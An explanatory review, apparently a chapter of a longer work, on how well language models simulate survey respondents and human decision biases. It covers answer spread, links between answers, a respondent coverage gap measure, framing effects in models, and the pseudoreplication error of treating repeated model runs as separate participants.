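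The averages were closer in Singapore. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Across 27 questions about immigration and ethics, the simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. On some questions the averages nearly matched. Real respondents gave euthanasia an average of 4.06 on a ten-point scale of how justifiable it is, and simulated respondents gave it 4.10 or 4.34, depending on how the questions were grouped.

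### Spread

One of Pew's questions shows how little an accurate average can mean. It asked how often people have trouble falling asleep.

| Answer | Real adults | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 0% |
| Most days | 14% | 1% |
| Some days | 36% | 77% |
| Rarely | 33% | 21% |
| Never | 10% | 0% |

With answers numbered from 1 to 5, the average is 3.3 for the real adults and 3.2 for the twins, but the standard deviation is about 1.0 for the adults and only 0.4 for the twins. A researcher who compared only the averages would call this an excellent match and miss that there are almost no insomniacs among the twins.

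Across the surveys, Pew Research Center found that 47 percent of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, while every answer was chosen by at least some real respondents. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) also reports that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. One would expect both the lack of variety overall and the exaggerated group differences if the model gave each twin the typical answer for that kind of person.

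The simulated sample lost even more variation in Singapore. Lam and colleagues ran each simulated person 30 times, which gave 60,360 simulated respondents. On average, the standard deviation of their answers was about 24 percent of the human one. The loss is larger when measured as variance, because a question that keeps a quarter of the standard deviation keeps only a sixteenth of the variance. On eight questions the standard deviation was zero to two decimal places. For instance, all of the simulated people said that taking bribes is never justifiable, while most but not all real people say so. On homosexuality, a subject on which Singaporeans are openly divided, the model's answers kept about 70 percent of the human standard deviation.

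Any method that predicts people's answers from limited information produces answers that vary less than the real ones. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* used a Taiwanese election survey from 2024 to test three language models, which predicted each person's answers to 14 questions from their demographics and their answers to 28 others. The researchers also trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on other people's answers to the same survey. The standard deviation of the forest's predictions was 72 percent of that of the real answers, compared with 84, 85 and 67 percent for the three language models.

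Predicting each person's most likely answer narrows the spread of answers. Suppose 60 percent of the people who share a profile support a policy. Predicting "support" for all of them is right 60 percent of the time, which is the best possible rate from the profile alone, but it makes the predicted group unanimous. Predicting "support" for a random 60 percent of them gives the right spread but is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A researcher who can't learn more about each person must therefore choose between predicting individuals as accurately as possible and matching the spread of answers in the population.

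This explains only some of Pew's results. The largest group of real respondents, 42 percent, thought China gains more from trade, so a model that gave every twin the most likely answer would produce a figure close to 98 percent. But most Americans said they sleep seven to nine hours a night, while 69 percent of the twins said five or six, so the twins' answers to that question were less varied and the most common one was also wrong.

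One weakness of the Taiwanese comparison is that the prompts told the language models how the whole population had answered each question, which probably helped them produce a realistic spread. A wide spread also doesn't show that a model assigned views to the right people. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, two of the three language models gave answers that varied more than the real ones, but the three averaged only 23 percent exact matches. The random forest's answers varied too little, yet 56 percent of them matched exactly.

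### Links between answers

In a real population, someone's answer to one question usually helps predict their answer to another. Lam and colleagues measured these links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for two unrelated questions to 1 for a perfect association. They calculated it for every pair of questions on the same subject whose answers varied, then checked whether the pairs that were strongly linked among real people were also strongly linked among simulated ones.

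When the questionnaire was spread over several separate conversations, the real and simulated links correlated at 0.28 for immigration and 0.57 for ethics. When the whole questionnaire was in one prompt, the correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.69. The mixture account would predict this rise, because a model with all of a respondent's answers in context has more to keep consistent. All four correlations are still far below the 0.998 or higher that Lam and colleagues got by resampling the real respondents.

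The single prompt could also make simulated people too consistent. Among real Singaporeans, the link between views on casual sex and on fornication was 0.40. In the single-prompt simulation it was 0.88, so knowing a simulated person's view on one was almost enough to predict their view on the other.

Some tests of these links cannot show whether they exist within individuals. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) examined a published score that compares how answers to different questions vary together across demographic groups. They proved that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of each group does not change the score. One woman's view on abortion could be combined with another woman's view on taxes and a third woman's religion, and the score would be the same. On one survey, respondents built from unrelated answers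 scored 0.994, compared with 0.995 when two halves of the real sample were scored against each other. A high score therefore shows that the groups differ in the right ways, but not that any respondent has a believable combination of opinions.

### Whole answer profiles

Kumagae and Kaneko therefore compare respondents' full sets of answers. If half of a town answered yes to all 100 questions in a survey and the other half answered no to all of them, every question would split 50/50. A program that tossed a coin for each answer would reproduce all 100 percentages, but nearly all its simulated people would answer yes to between 40 and 60 questions. Even the closest match among 100 simulated people would almost certainly disagree with any real townsperson on more than 30 questions.

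Their measure, the *respondent coverage gap*, looks for this kind of failure. It takes four steps:

1. Represent each person, real or simulated, by an answer profile, the complete list of that person's answers.
2. Define a distance between two profiles as the average difference over the questions both people answered. If every question is yes or no, this is the share of questions on which they disagree.
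3. For each real person, find the distance to the nearest simulated person. Then find the distance that 95 percent of real people fall within, so that a few very unusual people do not decide the result.
4. Divide by the same quantity calculated among the real people, using each person's distance to the nearest other real person.

As a formula, where H is the set of real people and G the set of simulated ones:

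coverage gap = (95th percentile of distances from H to nearest in G) / (95th percentile of distances from H to nearest other in H)

If 95 percent of real people have another real person within a distance of 0.20, but the same share have a simulated person only within 0.25, the gap is 0.25 divided by 0.20, or 1.25. A gap of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the real people as a second sample of real people would be. The division is needed because people with 100 answers each are always some distance apart, even when they come from the same population.

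Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions each from the US part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They divided respondents into overlapping groups by up to eight attributes, such as sex and age, and compared 100 real people with 100 simulated people at a time. They used six models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta to simulate people. Each prompt contained a persona and up to three of that simulated person's earlier answers.

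They compared the models with three statistical methods fitted to the real answers. The simplest draws each answer independently from the human percentages for that question. A *copula* also preserves how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated. The third is a mixture of two types of respondent, each with its own answer percentages.

| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
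|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Mixture of two types | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Independent draws | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |
| Six language models, percentages corrected | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |

All six models did worse than independent draws on both surveys. A real person was more likely to have a near match among respondents whose answers were drawn independently of one another than among the people a language model had simulated.

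However, the independent draws used the human percentages, which the models had to guess. Kumagae and Kaneko removed this advantage by adjusting each model's answers, question by question, until they matched those percentages. Every model then beat the independent draws, as the last row of the table shows. So the connections the models make between a person's answers are partly realistic, but errors in the percentages had hidden this. The connections were still worse than those of the mixture with only two types. A language model may contain a far richer mixture than that, but these prompts did not elicit it.

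The models failed in different ways. Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one. For Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this distance was unusually small. Their simulated people were all close to somebody real but were crowded around typical profiles, leaving less typical people without a match. This pattern suggests an average person repeated with small changes. On the election survey, some of the people simulated by GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20b held combinations of views unlike those of anyone in the real sample. This is closer to a population in which different people's answers have been mixed together.

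Several settings narrowed the gap, though no setting did as well as the copula. Showing the model all of a simulated person's earlier answers, instead of at most three, narrowed the gap in all twelve combinations of model and survey, and in two of them the model did significantly better than independent draws. Letting GPT-5.4 nano reason before answering also helped, with most of the improvement coming from allowing a little reasoning instead of none. The larger GPT-5.4 did better than the nano version on both surveys, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the smaller Gemini only on the election survey. On that survey, both larger models and GPT-5.4 nano with high reasoning effort matched independent draws or did very slightly better.

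Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 made little difference to coverage but produced more odd combinations. Simulating more people reduced the gap slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested at that scale still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, compared with 1.003 for the independent draws. If the trend continued, the models would need at least 500,000 simulated people per group to reach 1.

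Both surveys ask about opinions and behaviour, and Kumagae and Kaneko did not test choice problems, but the same difficulty applies to bias profiles. A silicon sample could reproduce the human framing gap and sunk-cost effect exactly, even though its simulated respondents combine the two biases in ways that real people do not.

### Named individuals

A simulated population that covers the real one well contains someone similar to each real respondent, but that may not be the simulated person meant to represent that respondent. Checking this requires comparing each simulated person with their real counterpart.

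Wang did so for up to 685 people in each of the survey's 30 countries, giving the models 20 facts about each person. The median correlation between people's real and simulated answers within a country was at most 0.028 for every combination of model and prompt. A simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to the real answers, but its higher correlation also shows that the facts contained information the models didn't use.

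Wang also ran one simulation twice. About 95 percent of the model's variation within a country was random, changing from one run to the next rather than reflecting consistent differences between the simulated people. By the reliability formula given earlier for tests of framing, that much noise would shrink a true correlation to about 22 percent of its size (the square root of 0.05). Averaging many runs per person might therefore raise the correlation from 0.028 to around 0.12, still below the regression's.

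Part of the failure came from the answer scales. Most prompts gave a range of numbers without saying what the ends meant, and the models often read scales backwards when a high number meant disagreement. On a set of 22 questions, describing both ends in words raised the individual correlation from 0.010 to 0.079. The models were also small and two years old, so newer ones might do better. However, matching a country's average answers more closely did not guarantee better predictions for individuals. The model's average answers fitted Switzerland much better than Israel, but its predictions for individuals were better in Israel.

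More information about each person seems to help. In the Taiwanese study, which supplied each person's answers to 28 other questions, the best model predicted 52 percent of the remaining answers exactly, and the random forest predicted 58 percent. But a rule that always gave the most common answer to each question would have been right 47 percent of the time, so the information about each person improved the model's accuracy by only about 5 points. The model was most accurate on questions closely tied to party loyalty.

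The simulated Singaporeans gave the same answer as their real counterparts about 40 percent of the time. This figure calls for the same caution, because Lam and colleagues do not report how often two unrelated Singaporeans agree. On questions such as theft and terrorism, where most people give the lowest rating, a simulated person can match a real one even if the model was given no information about that person.

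The strongest results for individuals come from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested GPT-3.5. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), they based each simulated person on a two-hour interview with a real one. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, these agents reached 85 percent normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Normalised accuracy is defined as:

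normalised accuracy = share of a person's answers the agent matches / share the person repeats when asked again later

If people repeat 80 percent of their own answers after two weeks and their agents match 68 percent, the normalised accuracy is 68 divided by 80, or 85 percent. Dividing by the repeat rate accounts for people's own inconsistency, since a simulation should not be expected to match someone's answers more often than she repeats them.

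Normalised accuracy does not allow for answers that most people share. If the Taiwanese respondents had also repeated 80 percent of their answers, always giving the most common answer would have had a normalised accuracy of 58 percent. So 85 percent is impressive, but a simulation that knew nothing about the individual could achieve part of it. Shared answers cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang reports that agents based on interviews or surveys also had smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups than agents based only on demographics.

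The success of interviews fits the mixture account, in which a fuller description matches fewer possible respondents. But Kumagae and Kaneko point out that Park and colleagues themselves say agents could predict each person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes correlate across the sample.

### Whether a simulated person has that person's biases

A digital twin that shares its original's opinions may not be swayed by the same wording. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, came closer to testing this than the survey studies did. They gave 1,648 people choice problems through a chatbot. Three problems, including a version of the disease problem, tested framing. The other three tested *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. In one of these, a professor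 chooses between two colleges, and some participants read that she already works at one of them.

Before the problem, each person had either an easy conversation with the chatbot, such as yes-or-no questions about music, or a demanding one with sums to do and details to remember. Language models then predicted each person's choice from their demographics and the conversation. GPT-4.1 was right 60 percent of the time for the disease-type problem, 63 percent for a choice between driving and public transport in which some people read a message about the environment, and 72 percent for a status-quo problem about dividing a budget.

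Those figures do not show that the model knew who was prone to bias. Each participant saw only one version of a problem, so nobody's own susceptibility was observable. A rule that looks only at the wording, and always predicts the choice which that wording favours, is right this often when the two groups are equal in size:

accuracy = 50% + half the framing gap

In the 1981 disease problem, with its 50-point gap, such a rule would be right about 75 percent of the time. It would make the same prediction for someone whom the wording had swayed and for someone who would have chosen that option anyway. Pilli and Nallur report each effect size as Cohen's h. If choices were centred on 50 percent, their participants' gaps on the disease-type problem were about 10 points after the easy conversation and 36 after the demanding one. The rule would then be right roughly 61 percent of the time, which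 is as good as GPT-4.1.

The simulated participants behaved much as if they followed this rule. When Pilli and Nallur told GPT-4.1 only that it was a participant in a study, its gaps on the same problem were about 77 and 94 points. None of the human groups described so far made choices that depended so heavily on wording. Pilli and Nallur set the temperature to 0, which probably accounts for part of the exaggeration because it turns slight leanings into near-certain choices.

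Another test suggests that the model made little use of what each person had said. Adding the earlier conversation raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 47 to 63 percent on the transport problem and from 62 to 76 percent on a problem about investments. But when Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text, accuracy hardly changed. The improvement must have come mainly from the chatbot's side of the conversation, which was the same for many participants.

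GPT-4.1 was better at reproducing the biases of the group as a whole. In 9 of 12 cases (six problems, each in two kinds of conversation), its results matched the human results on whether there was a significant bias. With the same simple instruction, the newer GPT-5 matched in only 4 of 12. Telling GPT-4.1 to be highly susceptible to bias made the match worse, because it then showed biases that the participants had not. The problems are famous, and Pilli and Nallur acknowledge that the models may be repeating patterns from published examples rather than imitating how people decide.

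To find out whether a twin shares its original's biases, a researcher would have to give both wordings to the person and the twin, then check whether people who reverse their choices have twins that do the same. Measurement error in the human scores also limits this comparison. If a framing test has a reliability of 0.25, even a simulation that captured each person's true susceptibility perfectly would correlate with the test scores at only 0.5.

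The profiles may also lack the necessary information. They contain demographics, opinions and sometimes a life story, but even scores on another framing test, or on a scale of how much someone enjoys thinking, are very weak predictors of how strongly wording will sway that person. A twin has a better chance of copying a person's general willingness to take risks, which varied far more between Wyszynski and Diederich's participants than the effect of wording did. It could then predict many of the person's choices correctly under either wording without sharing their susceptibility to framing.

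## Framing effects in models and what a repeated run counts as

In Pilli and Nallur's experiment, GPT-4.1's framing gaps were much larger than those of the people it was imitating. Other experiments on models have also found large gaps. All of a model's answers come from one system, so they may differ little from each other and shift together when the wording changes. This could produce large gaps even if wording sways models no more than it sways people.

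In an early study from 2023, Binz and Schulz reported that GPT-3 showed a framing effect on well-known short problems, according to Chandramouli and Gernand. That same year, Hagendorff and colleagues found that some other intuitive errors, which had appeared as models grew, mostly disappeared in later chat models. Framing effects have lasted longer, and all six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested showed one.

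### Large gaps and uniform choosers

The table gives the share of sure choices in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment when the models had no background cards. Each model's percentages are based on 120 runs per wording, divided equally among four topics. The last row shows the students' decisions after opening at most one card.

| Chooser | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Framing gap |
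|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points |
| Students | 69% | 49% | 19 points |

The students' 19-point gap is shaky because the loss problems came last and covered different topics, and because the students chose how many cards to open. They opened at most one card in 28 percent of the gain decisions and 54 percent of the loss decisions, perhaps because they were tired by the time they reached the loss problems, so the two percentages in the last row partly describe different students. Across all 792 decisions, the students made the sure choice 67 percent of the time under gain wording and 56 percent under loss wording, a gap of 11 points. That comparison covers the same students,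 but it includes many decisions that followed a lot of extra reading, and it cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the topic.

Even a reliable human figure would be hard to compare with a model's, because the same effect of wording changes a choice less when that choice is already nearly certain. This happened with Wyszynski and Diederich's more cautious participants, and also with Gemini 2.5 Flash in Chandramouli and Gernand's regression. Loss wording divided the model's odds of taking the sure option (the chance of taking it divided by the chance of not taking it) by about eight, both with no cards and with four, although the four-card estimate is imprecise. Yet over all versions of the problems, the gap between wordings fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 with four. Most of the cards gave reasons against gambling, and they made the model so cautious that the wording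 rarely changed its answer.

A population contains many people in the position of Gemini with its four cards. Suppose that loss wording divides everybody's odds of taking the sure option by 7.4. A person who leans neither way then has a 73 percent chance of taking it under gain wording and a 27 percent chance under loss wording, a gap of 46 points. But if people's leanings vary as much as those of Wyszynski and Diederich's online participants, the population's gap is only about 28 points, because many people are too cautious or too bold for the wording to matter much. With the narrower spread of their student participants, it is about 41 points. A model that leans neither way could therefore have a much larger gap than a population whose members are all just as sensitive to wording.

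Uniformity probably inflates some of the gaps in the table, but human leanings would have to be far more spread out for it to be the whole explanation. If every member of a population were as sensitive as Llama 4 Maverick, but their leanings were as spread out as the online participants', the population's gap would be roughly 57 points instead of 79, which is still three times the students' gap. The same calculation barely changes Gemini's 27 points, because Gemini already leaned towards caution. Chandramouli and Gernand avoid comparing the sizes of the gaps directly, because the tasks differed in too many ways.

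A model's percentage can also average over problems that it answers very differently. With cards, GPT-4.1 took the sure option in at least 89 of 90 runs on seven of the eight versions of the problems. The exception was the disease outbreak described in terms of deaths, where it did so in 66 of 90. Without the outbreak, its gap was 0 to 1 point, so the overall gap of 4 to 11 points describes none of the four topics well. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the model may have recognised the famous disease problem or reacted to the explicit mention of deaths.

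### Scores that favour a divided population

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about people. They gave choices between gambles to 360 Americans and to 20 models, asking each model every question 10 times at temperature 1. They treated the Americans as a single distribution of choices. By their measures, people were considerably less sensitive to whether a choice was worded as a gain or a loss than conversational models, their term for models without special training in mathematical reasoning. Reasoning models were nearly unaffected.

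Two of their scores matter here. Let p be the share of answers that choose option A, which may be the share of one model's runs or the share of people:

decisiveness = average over questions of the larger of p and 1 − p

frame consistency = 1 − average over pairs of questions of | p(gain) − (1 − p(loss)) |

Decisiveness runs from 0.5, when the answers to every question are evenly split, to 1, when all the answers to each question are the same. It measures how consistently a single model repeats its answers, whereas for 360 people who each answer once, it measures how much they agree with one another.

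The second formula gives a score of 0 to someone who answers both versions the same way, because Ge and colleagues changed the outcomes between versions instead of only rewording them. In one pair of questions, A is an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 and B is a sure gain of 3,500. In the loss version, these gains become losses of the same size. Someone who cares only about the average payoff takes A in the first version and B in the second, and scores 1.

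| Invented respondents | Choosing A, gains | Choosing A, losses | Decisiveness | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person who always takes A | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| One person who always takes B | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| A population with equal numbers of both | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

Every member of this population has the highest possible decisiveness and the lowest possible frame consistency. The two kinds of people depart from the standard in opposite directions, so their departures cancel out and the population as a whole has perfect frame consistency and the lowest possible decisiveness.

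Ge and colleagues also score *order consistency*, which falls when choices change with the order of the options. A person who always takes the first option reverses her choice when the options swap places, as does a person who always takes the second, so each scores 0. A population with equal numbers of the two scores 1, because their reversals cancel out and half the people choose option A in either order. People looked much steadier than conversational models on this score too.

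The two scores in the table are also linked by arithmetic. If the average of the larger share is D, then:

frame consistency ≥ 2 × (1 − D)

A population with a decisiveness of 0.6 therefore cannot score below 0.8 on frame consistency, whatever its members are like, while a model with a decisiveness of 0.95 can score as low as 0.1. Ge and colleagues found that the human pool was less decisive than the models, so some of the pool's apparent consistency comes from disagreement among its members.

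A more basic problem with using the score as evidence about framing is that it depends on the sum of the two shares choosing A, whereas the framing gap depends on the difference between them. Someone who takes the sure gain but gambles to avoid the loss, as prospect theory predicts, chooses B in the first version above and A in the second, and also scores 1. Someone who takes the sure option both times scores 0. This result therefore does not show that people are less sensitive to wording than conversational models, though they may well be.

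The same pooling affects the formal models that Ge and colleagues fitted to the choices. One parameter measures how strongly a chooser favours the better option, and a value near zero means the choice is close to a coin toss. They fitted it once for each language model and once for the whole human pool. For people it was 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, and they conclude that people were far less consistent when facing losses. But a pool of people with firm but opposite preferences would also produce a value near zero. The estimate is also weak, since its margin of error runs from 0.01 to 189.

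They also report that no leading model's choices correlated with the human pool's at more than 0.42, and conclude that models are not very human-like. That conclusion is fair if the models are treated as simulated populations. Judging whether a model resembles one person requires knowing how well one person's choices correlate with the pool's. When the odds are stated outright, the fit to the human choices implies that the share choosing A averages roughly 50 percent and varies between questions with a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. A randomly chosen member's answers would then correlate with the pool's shares at only about 0.2. A correlation of 0.42 is high by comparison, although averaging over ten runs raises the models' correlations.

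### Models that rarely vary

In the voting experiment with 82 models, the share choosing one option rose from 4.3 to 68.8 percent between two wordings. Everyone in the story has to choose A or B, and those who choose B die if fewer than half of people choose it. The first wording says that choosing A guarantees survival. The second emphasises that everyone survives if most people choose B. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* calls the two wordings logically equivalent, but the second never states outright that A is always safe, so a model has to infer it.

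The experiment used a temperature of 0.1, which can greatly widen the gap between two framings. If a model that answers immediately has a 0.45 probability of choosing B under one framing and 0.55 under the other at temperature 1, those probabilities become 0.12 and 0.88 at temperature 0.1. The gap grows from 10 points to 76. The large gap in this experiment could therefore come from a weak framing effect on models that were close to undecided.

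The low temperature also suggests that much of the 68.8 percent reflects differences between models that each nearly always gave one answer. The published totals combine all the models in a family, but some fit this explanation. Under the second wording, the 14 Claude models chose B in 200 runs, chose A in none and gave no valid answer in 80. That is what would happen if ten of the models chose B in all 20 of their runs and the other four never gave a valid answer. The seven Llama models chose B in 119 of 140 runs and the three Grok models in 41 of 60, and each total is one run away from a similar split. Not every model was so consistent, since four Doubao models that never varied could not have chosen B in 67 of 80 runs. Reasoning seems to have been one of the differences between models. Under the second wording, models chose B in 25 percent of runs with visible reasoning and 81 percent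 of the others.

A researcher can separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs by repeating each wording and counting how often the answer changes. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in medicine, money, careers and the law, and stated the chance of success at four levels. For example, one version gave a 60 percent chance of a good outcome, and the other gave a 40 percent chance of not getting it. Seven models, all at temperature 0, advised for or against the decision or answered "uncertain".

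The advice differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 percent of cases. In a further check on three of the models, with the prompts rephrased as ordinary conversation, answers differed 34.3 percent of the time between the two wordings and 7.1 percent of the time when the same wording was repeated, so variation between repeated runs accounts for only a small part of the changes. When Zhang and colleagues put both probabilities into the prompt, the rate of changed answers fell to 6.7 percent, about the same as when the wording was repeated.

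The changes were mostly small. In 0.63 percent of cases the answer went from yes to no or the reverse, and 98 percent of the changes were into or out of "uncertain". Loss wording usually moved the advice one step toward no, from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no. The models' ratings of the risk rose by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale. At temperature 0, a slight influence can change the answer if the model was nearly balanced between two answers, so a change in a third of cases is compatible with a weak but widespread effect. In a forced choice between two options, like the disease problem, some of these one-step changes might have appeared as full reversals. An experiment that reported only the size of the framing gap would then have made the models look more strongly biased than this one does.

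A percentage can also come from asking many different questions once each instead of one question many times. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models each question once per condition at temperature 0. When they swapped the order of two items to be compared, GPT-4o-mini changed its preference in 30 percent of comparisons, Llama-3.3-70B in 56 percent and Qwen2.5-72B in 66 percent. GPT-4o-mini might always change its preference on some comparisons and never on the rest, like a person who is swayed only when she has no strong view, so the result does not mean that it has a 30 percent chance of changing on any particular comparison.

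### Why 100 runs are not 100 participants

A doctor who measures one patient's blood pressure 100 times gets a precise figure for that patient, but still has only one patient. Reporting the readings as a study of 100 people would be *pseudoreplication*, which means treating observations that depend on one another as independent. Lin, whose review of psychological research on language models was cited earlier on option labels, gives the equivalent example of a researcher who collects 1,000 answers from one model at temperature 1 and analyses them as 1,000 participants. The resulting margins of error are much too narrow.

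Separate runs of a model don't affect each other, but whether they count as independent depends on the question. If we want to know how often this model gives the sure option to this prompt, each run is an independent draw, and 100 runs give a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. If we want to know how language models in general respond, or how people do, the runs are dependent because all 100 share that model's peculiarities, and more runs won't average those out.

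A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that a clustered sample is worth:

effective number = total runs / (1 + (runs per model − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between models rather than between runs of the same model. People's choices can be split the same way, into differences between people and one person's wavering. With 82 models and 20 runs each, there are 1,640 runs per wording. These would count as 1,640 independent observations if ρ were 0, but only about 91 if ρ were 0.9, little more than one per model.

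The voting experiment pools the runs within each family and tests them as separate cases. For the Mistral family, B went from 0 of 60 runs to 60 of 60, which gives a test statistic of 116 and a p-value below 0.001. But the family contains only three models, and if each were equally likely to move either way, all three would move in the same direction one time in four. The 120 runs are therefore excellent evidence about those three models but weak evidence about any other model the company might release. The conclusion is stronger for the Claude models. If ten of the 14 switched completely to B, counting models instead of runs would cut the statistic from 308 to about 13, which is still well beyond chance.

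The same problem arises with scenarios and wordings. Zhang and colleagues calculated their margin of error by resampling scenarios, keeping all seven models' answers to each scenario together. The resulting range, 30.5 to 34.4 percent, shows how the average might vary with other scenarios of the same kind, but not with other models. GPT-4o-mini changed its advice in 63 percent of cases and the other six models in 22 to 33 percent, so leaving it out would lower the average to about 27 percent, outside the stated range. Chandramouli and Gernand resampled runs, which does not measure how much results vary between paraphrases of a problem. When they paraphrased their problems without changing the numbers or the type of wording, the no-card gap varied between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

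Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to decide on the unit of analysis before they start. If they want to describe each model, they can reduce its runs to one summary figure. If they want to generalise further, they should use a statistical method that accounts for clustering, and report the number of clusters and how similar the answers are within each. Lin also recommends choosing the number of runs by the precision required, for instance by stopping once the margin of error on a five-point scale reaches 0.2. Otherwise a researcher can make any difference, however tiny, statistically significant by adding runs.

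Uniform answers also distort measures of effect size. Psychologists often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers. If a change of wording moves people's moral ratings by 0.3 on a seven-point scale and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standardised effect is 0.2, which most psychologists would call small. If the same change moves a model's ratings by 0.3 but those ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect is 3, which is very large, even though the model's ratings moved no further than the people's. Lin lists this restricted variation as a separate threat to such studies, and it is probably the clearest way in which uniformity can look like a stronger bias.

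Lin compares repeated runs to the many trials that one person completes in a laboratory experiment, but he does not regard a model as an ordinary experimental subject. Retesting a person shows how stable their traits are from one session to the next, whereas a model carries nothing over between runs, so retesting it shows only how much its answers vary for a given prompt. A score that stays the same over 100 runs may therefore reflect the prompt rather than a lasting trait of the model.

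Lin also does not treat the runs as a population by default. A researcher who uses a model to simulate people has to show that its answers match a particular human population in their averages, variation and correlations. Even then, he writes, the researcher is not claiming that the simulation matches individuals. Comparing average scores between people and a model requires evidence of *measurement invariance*, meaning that the test works in the same way for both. None of the framing experiments described here comes close to providing that evidence, so a statement such as "the model is four times as biased as people" has no clear meaning yet.

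A researcher therefore cannot create participants by relabelling runs. Suppose she divides 1,000 runs on the same set of gambles into 50 batches, calls each batch a participant, and fits a separate taste for risk to each. The 50 estimates will differ only by chance, because all the batches came from the same probabilities, though a graph of them will look much like a graph of individual differences. Among 50 people, some of the spread would reflect lasting differences, so many of those who took the most risks would do so again in a second round of questions, whereas a second 1,000 runs would put the batches in an unrelated order.

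Persona prompts create real differences between the batches, but the personas still share one model. If Pew Research Center had used ten times as many digital twins, its margin of error would have been narrower, but it would still have greatly overstated how many Americans think China gains more from trade.

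## Tests that tell one inconsistent chooser from a mixture of consistent ones

To tell an undecided chooser from a divided population, a researcher needs to compare related answers, such as the same persona's answers to both wordings or two answers from one conversation.

### Crossing personas, wordings and runs

Suppose a researcher writes ten persona prompts, gives each persona the disease problem in both gain and loss wording, and repeats every combination in 20 fresh runs. That makes 400 answers, 20 for each combination of persona and wording. The table shows the expected number of sure choices out of 20 for three invented models, first under gain wording and then under loss wording.

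| Personas | One noisy chooser | Frame-proof personas | Personas who all reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 14, 6 | 20, 20 | 20, 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 14, 6 | 0, 0 | 20, 0 |
| 8 to 10 | 14, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 20 |
| All ten | 70%, 30% | 50%, 50% | 70%, 30% |

In the first model, the persona prompts make no difference, and every persona leans towards the sure option under gain wording and away from it under loss wording. In the second, each persona has a firm answer that the wording never changes. In the third, every persona switches its answer when the wording changes, seven in the expected direction and three in the other. The first and third models have the same totals, with a 40-point framing gap, so readers of a study that published only the totals could not tell the two models apart.

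The cells also allow a finer split than the earlier one into variation within and between personas. The new parts are the average effect of the wording and the differences between personas in how they respond to it.

| Source of variation | One noisy chooser | Frame-proof personas | Personas who all reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between personas | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average effect of wording | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
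| Differences in response to wording | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Between runs of the same cell | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the average squared error when each cell is predicted from the persona's own average and the average effect of the wording. In the last model, the prediction under gain wording is 70 percent for every persona. Seven personas are at 100 percent and three are at 0, so the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. The first and third models have the same amount of variation, but it comes from indecision in the first and from stable differences between personas in the third.

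Real counts would be less tidy. A persona with a 70 percent chance of taking the sure option will usually take it between 10 and 18 times in 20, and this scatter can look like a difference between personas. About 4 percent of the noisy chooser's variation would appear to come from the personas with 20 runs per cell, and about 13 percent with six. A researcher can estimate this share from the runs and subtract it. Extreme cells, such as 20 sure answers out of 20, are easier to interpret, because a persona with a 70 percent chance would produce that result less than once in a thousand tries.

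Runs with no persona prompt also help. If the model has a large framing gap without a persona but every persona gives the same answers under both wordings, the wording may have been changing which respondent the model simulated. Nakajima's study of GPT-4.1 used a similar design. Rewording the instructions had a large effect without a persona but a small average effect with one. The small average could mean that the wording hardly affected any persona, or that it made some more cooperative and others less, and only the separate results for each persona can show which.

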